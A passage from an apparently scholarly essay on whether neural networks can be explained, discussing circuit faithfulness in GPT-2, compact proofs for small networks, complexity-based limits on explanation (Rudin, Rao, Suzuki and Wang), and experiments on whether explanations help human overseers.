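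The figure of 87 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, F is an average over many sentences, so errors can cancel. If the model scores 3 on one sentence and 4 on another, a circuit that scores 4 and 3 has no gap. Second, the tests cover only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the model's other layers running throughout, although the model can't do the task if all of those layers after the first are disabled. The score measures how well 26 heads can stand in for 144, and much of the computation remains unexplained.

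The account did help the researchers make a new prediction. If the model works by finding the name that occurs twice, a sentence that repeats both names should cause errors. When they added a remark about Mary to the story, the model preferred "John" in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. An additional remark about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that somebody could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. Still, the researchers correctly answered the kind of what-if question that Ylikoski and Kuorikoski use to measure understanding.

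### Proving that an explanation covers every case

A proof that covers every possible input can rule out surprises that disabling heads on a sample of sentences might miss. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this with 151 very small networks that they had trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

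Such a network has about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running it on all of them proves how accurate it is, without any insight into how it works. But each additional number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64, so this method soon becomes infeasible.

An explanation can shorten the proof. To prove that the loan network always follows the rule "*a*, or exactly one of *b* and *c*", we could check all eight applications. Or we could use the facts that *b* and *c* matter only through their sum and that h2 − 2·h3 is never negative. If *a* is 1, the final sum is then at least 1 and the network approves, whatever *b* and *c* are. That settles four applications in one step. If *a* is 0, we need to check only the three possible values of *b* + *c*, so the proof takes four steps instead of eight.

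Someone who understands only the part about *a* can prove that the rule is right for at least four of the eight applications, but has to treat the other four as possible errors. This guarantee of 50 per cent accuracy is true but loose, because the rule is right for all eight.

Gross and colleagues found that their networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copy whatever gets the most attention. The order of the four numbers hardly matters. They used part of this account to restrict the proof to inputs that contain at most three different numbers. The proof took about 2²⁵ arithmetic operations, some four million times fewer than the roughly 2⁴⁷ needed to run every input. It guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent, compared with a true accuracy of 99.92 per cent. A proof that used the whole account took about 2²¹ operations but guaranteed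 only 70.2 per cent.

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees because a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. This makes the guarantee a strict way to grade an explanation. One simplification in the short proofs treats a table of numbers inside the network as if it contained a single pattern. This was more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others, and proofs of the same length gave better guarantees where it was more accurate.

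The researchers also measured how much understanding a proof uses by counting the quantities that its account of the network leaves open. Running every input leaves about a billion open, while the proof with the 95.3 per cent guarantee leaves about 16,000. This number can fall without anyone understanding anything, so it is closer to what de Regt, writing about Hempel, called objective understanding than to anything a psychologist could test.

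Assuming the worst everywhere can make a guarantee worthless, as Gross and colleagues found when they simplified several tables separately. Each simplification caused only a small error, but they couldn't rule out that the errors reinforced one another, so they had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small in practice. If so, a large network might be reliable without any compact proof of its reliability. Their own networks had one layer and performed a toy task, and they say the proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about how the networks work.

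### How far such accounts reach

Nobody can write proofs of this kind for a large language model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published attribution graphs, a less strict method that works on larger models. They first train a stand-in that imitates some of the model's layers using patterns that people can read. For a single prompt, they then graph how strongly each active pattern contributes to later patterns and to the output. Wherever the stand-in departs from the real model, they add a correction, which appears in the graph as a contribution that nobody can interpret. They can then calculate what share of the influence on the output runs through readable patterns rather than corrections.

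The researchers reported that these graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, what they found covered only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The figure of a quarter depends on when the researchers were satisfied, so it measures their feeling of comprehension more than completeness. The share of influence that runs through readable patterns is a better measure of completeness, although it too covers one prompt at a time.

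An explanation can also fail when the wording changes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits that automatic methods had found in GPT-2 for different versions of the task with two names. Its faithfulness scores are on a different scale from Wang and colleagues' and can be negative. One circuit, found on ordinary sentences with two people, scored 0.07 on those sentences, −0.28 on passive versions and −0.62 on sentences with three people. These circuits kept only 5 per cent of the model's connections, so larger ones may do better. But someone who reads that researchers have found "the circuit for indirect objects" could easily assume that it covers all such sentences.

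Hempel held that an explanation can be complete only for a fact as stated in a sentence. A circuit's score likewise holds only for the inputs, performance measure and method of disabling parts used to compute it.

### Two explanations, one network

Two explanations may pass the same tests and still contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case that Wu and colleagues noticed in 2024. Two groups of researchers had studied how the same model carries out the same mathematical task. Each had a seemingly valid explanation of the model's inner steps, but the two explanations were inconsistent.

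In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network's internal states.

The same year, Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that a common test of such matches can pass networks that don't run the proposed algorithm. In this test, a researcher proposes an algorithm, such as "cross out the repeated name", and a translation that specifies which pattern in the network stands for which step. She then copies a pattern from one run of the network into another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network will pass this test for any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated.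 In their experiments, even language models with random weights passed the test for an algorithm that does the task with Mary and John, though the models couldn't do the task themselves.

A code-breaker who can write his own codebook after seeing the text has a similar problem. If the codebook is long enough, he can read any message into any page, but the message comes from the codebook.

Some cases of several explanations are less worrying. For the two approved applicants, "h1 was enough" and "h2 was enough" are both true, and the test of completeness correctly leads us to include both. There is also still a fact about what a network does, because its one set of weights and a given input fix every intermediate value. A printout of all the numbers has no competing alternative, but competing explanations appear when somebody replaces the printout with a description that people can read. Such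 a description needs a translation, and the tests don't determine which translations are acceptable.

Someone who accepts completeness as the only standard must therefore either settle for the printout or add a rule for choosing between readable accounts that score equally well. The obvious rule is to allow only simple translations, but simplicity isn't part of completeness, so she would have to argue that simple accounts are more likely to be true or that people need them.

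Williams and colleagues might reply that we needn't choose between rival accounts, since they recommend judging each way of dividing up a network by its usefulness for a purpose. This is reasonable as long as the accounts make the same predictions. But contradictory explanations that have passed the same tests so far may still predict different results for an experiment nobody has tried, and in that case researchers should run the experiment.

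### An explanation already inside the network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a network that handles new examples well already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the steps that lead from input to output. They call the ideal description of these steps the "ur-explanation" and believe it is the single right explanation to look for.

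They therefore divide faithfulness in two. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's, layer by layer. In the earlier loan network, replacing h2 and h3 with max(0, b − c) and max(0, c − b) gives the same final sum for every applicant. As an explanation of the original network, this version would be behaviourally faithful. But for an applicant with *b* = *c* = 1, it gives 0 and 0 where the network has 2 and 1, so it describes the wrong steps. Wang and colleagues' first formula couldn't detect this mistake because it compares only outputs.

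Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. The explanations must be about the network itself, not a larger product built around it, such as a chatbot with a search tool. They must be ontic, which here means they refer to things that really exist in the network. They must trace the causes step by step without gaps, as Salmon wanted, and they must make predictions that could be false.

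None of the four conditions refers to a reader, but the same paper says that the best explanation depends on who wants it. People start with different concepts, and someone who needs a guarantee about a model's safety requires more precision than someone who only wants to nudge its behaviour. These statements are compatible if the conditions determine what counts as an explanation and the reader's needs determine which one to give. Railton had drawn the same distinction between his ideal text and the information people exchange.

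Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat human comprehension as a condition for success. They argue that the field can't reach its goal if networks depend heavily on "alien concepts", which would matter to what a network computes but which no human could ever grasp. They therefore propose a conjecture called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of it.

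The paper offers no argument that the conjecture is true and invites others to prove or refute it. The conjecture is also vague, since nobody has yet defined the class of systems it covers or what would count as "most". The weak form might not reassure someone who has to oversee a model, because the part nobody understands could be the part that causes harm. A true, gap-free account of alien concepts would still meet all four conditions of the definition, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi need optimism only because they want people to understand the result.

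### A list of virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect virtues from the philosophy of science to help choose between rival explanations, and they give most of these virtues a formula. They define accuracy, for instance, as the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true.

Another virtue, co-explanation, is how well an explanation connects separate observations. The formula divides the probability that the explanation gives to all the observations together by the product of the probabilities it gives to each, then takes the logarithm. Suppose that two applicants gave the same answers and the bank's network approved both. One explanation is only that the network treats identical applicants alike. If this leaves the verdict open, each approval has a probability of ½, and so does the pair, because one approval guarantees the other. This explanation scores log(½ ÷ ¼), or log 2. An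 explanation that treats the verdicts as two separate coin tosses gives the pair a probability of ¼, so it scores log(¼ ÷ ¼), or 0.

An explanation is "hard to vary" if small changes to it don't improve the balance between its accuracy and its complexity. This criterion counts against an explanation that starts with "approve if *a*" and adds exceptions for cases that don't fit. Each exception makes the explanation more accurate but also longer, and a single different rule may cover all those cases.

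The list also includes Kitcher's unification and Hempel's use of general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that researchers who study the insides of networks often neglect both, along with simplicity and co-explanation. They think compact proofs are promising because these take many of the virtues into account.

The list includes simplicity, but only because Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard all the virtues as signs of truth, and it doesn't include ease of understanding. Their formulas are better suited to judging truth than to judging whether a reader could follow an explanation. One measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, but a very short program may take billions of steps that nobody could follow. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, either. And because the list doesn't assign weights to the virtues, two researchers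 who agree on every score can still prefer different explanations if one cares more about simplicity and the other about predicting new data.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, avoid part of this problem by ranking the virtues. They first require an explanation to be faithful within an error limit that the user sets, and then look for the least complex explanation within that limit. They would like it to cover every component of the model, but they point out that describing each component as "a mathematical function" would be enough to do that. So they also require the description of each part to be detailed enough for somebody to reconstruct what the part does, within the permitted error. This is a stricter kind of completeness than Wang and colleagues tested, because it applies to each part that the explanation covers and not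 only to the final output.

### The whole system or the useful part

These tests leave open how much of a network researchers should try to explain. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that most work on explainable AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, looking for the right method for a particular person with a particular question, such as an applicant who wants to know what to change. They accept that this often works, but they think safety requires understanding how the system functions as a whole, because nobody can test a model on every input it might receive.

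Kästner and Crook call such understanding "holistic" and distinguish it from what computer scientists call a global explanation. A chart of how income affects a bank's decisions on average is global because it concerns the whole model, but it shows almost nothing about how the model's parts work together. They recommend finding this out by taking the network apart, as biologists did with the nerve cell, though they concede that this takes much more time and labour.

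One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP may classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary tests hadn't led anyone to expect this. A method that highlights the label as important doesn't explain why the label outweighs the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand.

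The example is good evidence for looking inside a network, but weaker evidence for seeking holistic understanding. The researchers explained the mistake by finding one kind of neuron, without an account of the whole model. Making sure that CLIP had no other such weaknesses would require a far more complete account. The value of a partial account therefore depends on whether one wants to explain a known failure or rule out unknown ones.

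Researchers disagreed over this question in late 2025. In December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. It would instead start from concrete safety problems, choose tasks on which it could measure progress, and try the simplest method first, even if it didn't involve looking inside the model. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older ambition of fully understanding how networks work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability among six orientations in the field.

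The pragmatic programme judges an account of a network by what people can do with it, so it resembles the view that understanding is an ability. It doesn't depend on the network having a single right description, so the results of Méloux and Sutter are less of a problem for it. Two incompatible accounts can both be useful if they help a team find a hidden fault. The programme's weakness is the choice of tasks, because engineers who learn to catch faults they planted in a test model may be no better at catching a fault that nobody thought of.

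The ambitious programme also aims at those unforeseen faults, but its progress is harder to demonstrate. A circuit with a high score may still omit backup components, as the one in GPT-2 did, or describe steps that the network doesn't take. Gross and colleagues' guarantees would resolve this uncertainty because they cover every input and count whatever the explanation omits as a possible error, but so far they exist only for networks far smaller than the ones people worry about.

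## 2019 to 2026: can an explanation be both short and complete?

The ambitious researchers' task would be easier if every network had a complete explanation short enough to read. Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) that a black box can't have one, writing that "Explanations must be wrong." By "black box" she means a model that is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or one that its owner keeps secret.

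She is talking about surrogate models. A surrogate that agreed with the black box on every input could replace it, so if anyone still needs the black box, the surrogate must disagree with it on at least one input.

The sixteen-number network seems to be a counterexample, since the rule "*a*, or exactly one of *b* and *c*" is right for all eight applications. Rudin would answer that the bank should then use the rule, and that the network was readable all along. That answer makes her claim about surrogates hard to dispute, but the claim doesn't cover explanations that are true but incomplete, such as "the network approves everyone with *a* = 1".

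Rudin also argues that a surrogate that agrees with the original model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, so nobody can trust the surrogate or the black box. That is a little too strict, because anyone with access to both models can check whether they agree on a given case. But they may reach the same prediction in different ways. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS uses only things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She would call such a surrogate a summary of the predictions rather than an explanation.

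Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier. In one of Rudin's examples, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so neither shows why the network chose one label over the other.

### Using the readable model instead

Rudin proposes building readable models from the start, at least for high-stakes decisions. She reports that three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. The rules also leave less room for clerical error. If people mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

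She came to this view while predicting failures in New York City's power grid. On a fixed set of data, different methods varied in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. But engineers could read the simple models and point out errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions considerably.

Rudin still held this position in August 2026, when she told Scallan (2026, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*) that she and her collaborators had proved results supporting it. When data are noisy, simple models can do as well as complex ones under very general conditions. Suppose three in ten borrowers with identical records fail to repay because of bad luck. No model can predict which ones, and a complex pattern that seems to pick them out in old data probably won't hold for new borrowers. Rudin adds that many models often fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call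 these models a Rashomon set, and if the set is large, it often includes a simple one.

This is a good reason to try a readable model first for loans or parole. But a readable model doesn't help explain a black box already in use, because equally accurate models can give different verdicts. Two models that are each wrong about 15 per cent of people can disagree about up to 30 per cent. The argument from noise is also weaker for tasks such as writing a computer program, where luck has little effect on whether the answer is right. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes tasks might require a black box, though she had not yet come across one.

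### Counting the short descriptions

Some models can't have a short exact description, because there are more models than short descriptions. Suppose an application form has ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer them, and a model either approves or refuses each completed form, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ strings of at most 100 bits, and in any fixed language each string describes at most one model, so fewer than one model in 2⁹²³ has an exact description that short.

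Allowing mistakes helps less than one might expect. If a description may be wrong about 10 per cent of the forms, it can serve for every model that differs from it on at most 102 of them. There are at most about 2⁴⁸⁰ such models. The exponent is 1,024 × H(0.1), where H is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

H(0.1) is about 0.469, so covering all 2¹⁰²⁴ models takes at least 2¹⁰²⁴ ÷ 2⁴⁸⁰ = 2⁵⁴⁴ descriptions, and a typical model needs about 544 bits. These numbers grow quickly as the form gets longer.

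| Yes-or-no questions | Possible forms | Bits for a typical model, no errors | Bits for a typical model, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 544 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1 million | about 557,000 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 1.1 billion | about 570 million |

For ten questions, 544 bits is short enough to read, since it is about 78 characters of plain text. But the characters would have no pattern, and few people would learn anything from them.

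### Rao's three-way choice

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) builds a general theory on this kind of reasoning. Rao treats an AI system as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function *g* that approximates *f*. The Kolmogorov complexity of *g*, written K(*g*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *g*. An explanation counts as readable if K(*g*) is below some limit that represents how much complexity people can handle.

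Rao's "complexity gap theorem" states that if K(*g*) is smaller than K(*f*) by more than a constant, *g* must differ from *f* on at least one input. This is because if they agreed on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so the shortest program for *f* couldn't be longer.

This is true, but K(*f*) can be much smaller than the network, because an exact rule for *f* can be far shorter than a list of the weights.

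Rao then argues that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. Regulators would have to limit how complex the models are, tolerate errors, or give up on understandable explanations. Rao reasons that a sufficiently powerful model will be too complex for any readable explanation to match exactly, and that the error becomes serious as the gap in complexity grows.

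The last step doesn't follow. Suppose a model for the 30-question form approves an application exactly when the first answer is yes, except on 1,000 randomly chosen forms. Specifying the exceptions typically takes about 21,000 bits, so the model has no short exact description. Yet "approve if the first answer is yes" is wrong for fewer than one form in a million. With longer forms and more exceptions, the complexity can grow without limit while the error rate stays this low.

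In reply, Rao could measure an explanation by its worst error, so that one wrong verdict counts as much as a million. The conclusion would then hold for yes-or-no verdicts, but it would mean only that the explanation makes at least one mistake. Whether 1,000 mistakes are negligible depends on what happens to the applicants affected.

Another of Rao's theorems is false as stated. According to the theorem, for nearly every function that gives a random yes or no for each input, any description even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is wrong for at least a quarter of inputs. But a description could store 60 per cent of the answers and, for the rest, always give whichever answer is more common among them. It would be wrong for at most 20 per cent of inputs and, for large tables, take up only a little over 60 per cent of the space. The proof fails because it adds up a small probability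 over all the short descriptions, and there are too many of them for the total to stay small. It does work for descriptions up to about 18 per cent of the table's length.

Rao also considers functions whose output changes only gradually as the inputs change. You can always approximate such a function by dividing the space of inputs into small cells and recording one output for each. With ten inputs, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of cells by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Rao concludes that models with many inputs are especially hard to explain. But this calculation gives only an upper limit on the length needed. For example, the average of a thousand inputs also changes gradually, and it can be described in one line.

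The same method gives a more hopeful result when the data a model actually receives vary in only 10 independent ways, even if each item consists of 1,000 numbers. The number of cells then grows with the tenth power of the required precision rather than the thousandth.

### Suzuki and Wang's four conditions

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, study systems whose outputs may be partly random, such as chatbots and image generators. They argue that an AI and its explanation can't meet all of the following conditions:

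- **A complex task:** even given the input, the right output has no short description.
- **Good performance:** the AI gives the right output a high probability.
- **Complete faithfulness:** a fixed program can use the explanation to calculate the probability of every output, as precisely as anyone likes.
- **Interpretability:** people can understand the explanation.

Nobody has an agreed mathematical definition of interpretability. Suzuki and Wang get around this by assuming only that an interpretable explanation must be short. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, they prove that

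−log₂ Q(y | x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y | x).

Here Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI gives output *y* for input *x*, and C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints *y* when given *x*.

The proof treats the explanation as part of such a program. Since the explanation determines the probability of every output, we can use it to build a code that gives likely outputs short codewords. An output with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ gets a codeword of about *n* bits. The explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoder together make a program that prints *y*, which can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so.

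Suppose the right answer to some request has a complexity of 5,000 bits. If a completely faithful explanation of the AI takes 1,000 bits, the AI can produce that answer with a probability of at most about 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰. The explanation would need about 4,999 bits for that probability to reach one half.

The main argument works, but its consequences are weaker than Suzuki and Wang suggest. A program can print the output *y* by containing a copy of it, so C(y | x) can't be much greater than the length of *y*. For a model that answers "approve" or "refuse", the inequality therefore implies nothing. For a chatbot that gives 500-word answers, it doesn't rule out a complete explanation of about 500 words, which would take two minutes to read at the average speed Suzuki and Wang cite. Images contain far more data, so the minimum length of a complete explanation could be much higher for an image generator.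 It could also be much higher if a network's internal values count as part of its output, as Suzuki and Wang propose for explanations of its inner workings.

Suzuki and Wang's inequality can require far fewer bits than a complete description needs. Suppose a network has memorised a telephone directory of a million random ten-digit numbers and gives the right one for each name. By the counting argument, a complete description typically needs about 33 million bits. The inequality requires only about 33, the amount of information in one number, unless a single query asks for the whole directory.

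Randomness weakens the result further. If a thousand replies to a question would be equally good, even a perfect model can give each only a small probability. The first term of the inequality is then already large, so the explanation may not have to contribute anything. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nothing follows about the explanation's length if one measures the task by its average unpredictability, or entropy, instead of C. They reply that the two measures can differ greatly, as in a task whose right answer is always the same long string without a pattern. The answer isn't random, but an AI that performs well must have stored the string, and a complete explanation must contain it. The example is valid, though it resembles a memorised document more than a conversation. They also concede that nobody can calculate the complexity of a real task in practice, and they only hypothesise that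 tasks like writing text are complex enough for the result to matter.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations of AI will always be incomplete, and that researchers should explain the parts that matter for a given use. This advice may be good, but their result covers only perfect faithfulness, so it doesn't rule out a short explanation that is almost perfectly faithful. Gross and colleagues' compact proofs give more direct evidence of a trade-off, since the shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, though only for tiny networks.

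### Trained networks are not typical functions

A network's weights are proof that it is unusually simple. A typical function of 1,000 yes-or-no inputs would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits to specify, more than any computer could store. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small language model with 7 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 56 billion bits. That is far less, but at their estimate of human reading speed, it would still take about 14 years to read day and night.

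So we can learn very little about a particular network from the count of all possible functions. Its shortest exact description might be nearly as long as the list of weights, or it might be a single line, as for the small loan network. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network with 5,000 units and up to 25 million possible connections. The connections follow a regular pattern that confines the network's activity to six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to describe its state at any moment.

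Nobody knows how close real language models come to either extreme. No general method can find the shortest program, so researchers can show that a network has a short description only by finding one, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### A hundred lines of code

For some networks, the training recipe is a complete description that is easy to obtain and may be much shorter than the weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, although the trained network has millions of weights. They think such networks are much easier to understand through the code that produces them than through their trained connections. They suspect the same is true of brains, and want neuroscientists to pay more attention to learning and development.

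The code determines the weights only in combination with the training data, the starting value for the random choices (the "seed"), and a fixed order for the arithmetic. Anyone with this recipe and enough computing power can reproduce the network exactly. A network that learns a board game by playing against itself needs no recorded games, so its recipe could be thousands of times shorter than its weights. A large language model's recipe is usually much longer than its weights because it includes the training text.

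Under Hempel's conditions, a recipe can explain any output, because together with a law about computers it implies the weights and therefore the output. It also helps explain why the network has those weights and not others, which the weights themselves can't. But to learn from the recipe how the network will treat a certain kind of applicant, an overseer would have to train the network and run it, and she would then have the same network she couldn't understand before. *On Simplicity and Complexity* makes a similar point about researchers who know every connection in an artificial network and its full training history.

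Parts of a recipe can be more useful than the whole. Buijsman pointed out that training a face recognition system mostly on light-skinned faces helps to explain why it does worse on others. Somebody had to pick that fact out of the training data, and a complete recipe doesn't indicate which facts to pick.

### Short and baffling, long and clear

Rao takes Kolmogorov complexity to correspond to the mental effort needed to understand a function. Suppose a bank numbers its applications and approves each one if the digit of pi at that position is even. This rule is complete, exact and one sentence long. Yet without a computer or a table of digits, hardly anyone could say whether the bank approves application number 4,000,000. The reader knows why the bank approves or refuses each application, but can't say whether changing its number would change the decision.

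Suzuki and Wang need only the weaker assumption that a long explanation can't be interpretable. They consider an apparent exception, the string "01" repeated a million times, and answer that it is equivalent to a short program that prints "01" a million times. The telephone directory is a better exception. Its numbers have no pattern, so it has no short equivalent, but anyone who knows the alphabet can understand a machine that looks names up in it. People need only one entry at a time, and changing one entry doesn't affect the others. A neural network's weights are usually much harder to use, because thousands or billions of them may contribute to a single answer. The number of steps from a question to its answer can therefore matter more to a reader than the explanation's total length.

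An overseer may not need a description of everything a model does, either. Suppose a model for the form with 30 questions approves everyone whose first answer is yes and looks up everyone else in a table of random verdicts. The table has more than 500 million entries, so the whole model has no short exact description. But "it approves everyone whose first answer is yes" has no exceptions. If the model checks that answer first and uses the table only when it is no, one sentence can explain why it approves these people. Hempel would count that sentence as a complete explanation of their approval, and neither the counting argument nor the theorems of Rao and of Suzuki and Wang rule it out.

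## 2018 to 2026: what human overseers need, in experiments and in law

Even a true sentence about one group of applicants could help a human overseer, the person responsible for checking, correcting or stopping a learned system. She has to predict what the system will do with new inputs, notice when its output is wrong, and know when to step in. An explanation can help with one of these tasks but not another. For example, if she knows the short rule for the small loan network, she can predict every verdict, but she can't tell from the rule which refusals were mistakes because it doesn't cover who repays loans.

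Researchers test whether people can predict a model's behavior by showing them an input and asking what the model will output. To test whether people notice errors, they include cases the model gets badly wrong and measure how far people's answers differ from the model's.

To test whether people know when to step in, researchers instead compare the person and model together with whichever of the two does better alone. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients and a doctor is right about 70, including 15 of the 20 that the model gets wrong. If she overrules the model only for those 15, together they are right about 95. If she also overrules it for 20 patients it was right about, they are right about only 75, fewer than the model alone.

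### One bedroom, three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 1,250 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a formula that multiplied each fact about an apartment by a fixed number and added the results. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. For some, the model used two facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area), and for others it used eight. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so that only the presentation differed.

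For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict. Then they saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, there was no detectable difference in how closely they followed the model compared with people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact version. Following the model would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate than they were.

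The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms an apartment has, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this prediction than those who couldn't. The invented apartment has no true price to compare with, but participants who saw the formula also made worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Both results appeared again when 750 new people did the experiment with prices typical of the United States.

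Two further experiments suggest that people who saw the formula were distracted by the numbers and overlooked the bathrooms, rather than trusting the formula too much. When participants gave their own estimates before seeing the model's, those with the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier rounds. When a line of text pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly vanished.

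The eight-fact formula describes the model completely, and anyone willing to do the sums could have worked out its prediction. But in an analysis that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned in advance, the people who received the formula were worse at guessing the model's prediction than every other group, including people who had seen no formula. A complete account left these readers less able to answer questions about the model than no account did, though they were laypeople, and a trained appraiser might have coped.

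Van der Waa and colleagues found a similar split in *Evaluating XAI* (2021), which tested advice about insulin doses for people with diabetes. Rule-based explanations slightly improved people's understanding of the system. But both they and example-based explanations seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than advice alone.

Experiments like these were the exception. In 2021, Keane and colleagues reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, which tell a rejected applicant, for example, what would have got her approved. Only 36 of the papers reported a study with users.

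### What an explanation adds to advice

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. Each was expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People working with an AI did much better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. So the overseers in these experiments often overruled a better model too freely or accepted too much from a worse one.

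Those figures mix the effect of an explanation with the effect of the advice it comes with. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, separates them using 33 studies in which people chose between two answers. Advice with an explanation beat no help by 0.52. It beat the same kind of advice without an explanation by 0.09, in comparisons involving 7,706 people. A gain of 0.09 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

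Even this may overstate the gain. Haag graded each study for its risk of bias, for instance from leaving out participants or failing to report how people were assigned to groups. The gain was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk ones, and the second figure is small enough to be chance. The type of explanation made no detectable difference, whether it highlighted important inputs, gave similar examples or described a change that would reverse the output.

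Explanations may still help people understand models. Haag wanted to compare performance on the task itself, so he left out experiments in which people had to predict the model's output. The apartment experiments show that predicting a model's output well doesn't always go with doing the task well. An average effect near zero can also include cases where explanations help. In one of the largest trials, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, had 4,302 laypeople sort radiology reports into normal and abnormal, with no AI, with a prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. The explanations improved performance.

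In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people and an AI together outperformed either alone on every task, but adding explanations seemed to help no more than showing only the AI's confidence.

Reviews differ on how often explanations help doctors. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of whether explanations changed performance. They helped in five, made no difference in six and did harm in two. A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies, but many of those studies compared doctors before and after they received help. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent when doctors received an AI's assistance and its explanations together, and such a comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

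In some studies mentioned in the first of these reviews, explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the AI's advice was wrong. An overseer should lose trust in that case, but the result would look like a failure on a questionnaire. A trust rating alone therefore doesn't show whether an explanation is working.

### Finding out whether one was right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspect that the experiments are part of the problem. They reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only ten papers included a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

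| Explanations shown | Hedges' *g*, pair against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| with feedback on the right answer | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

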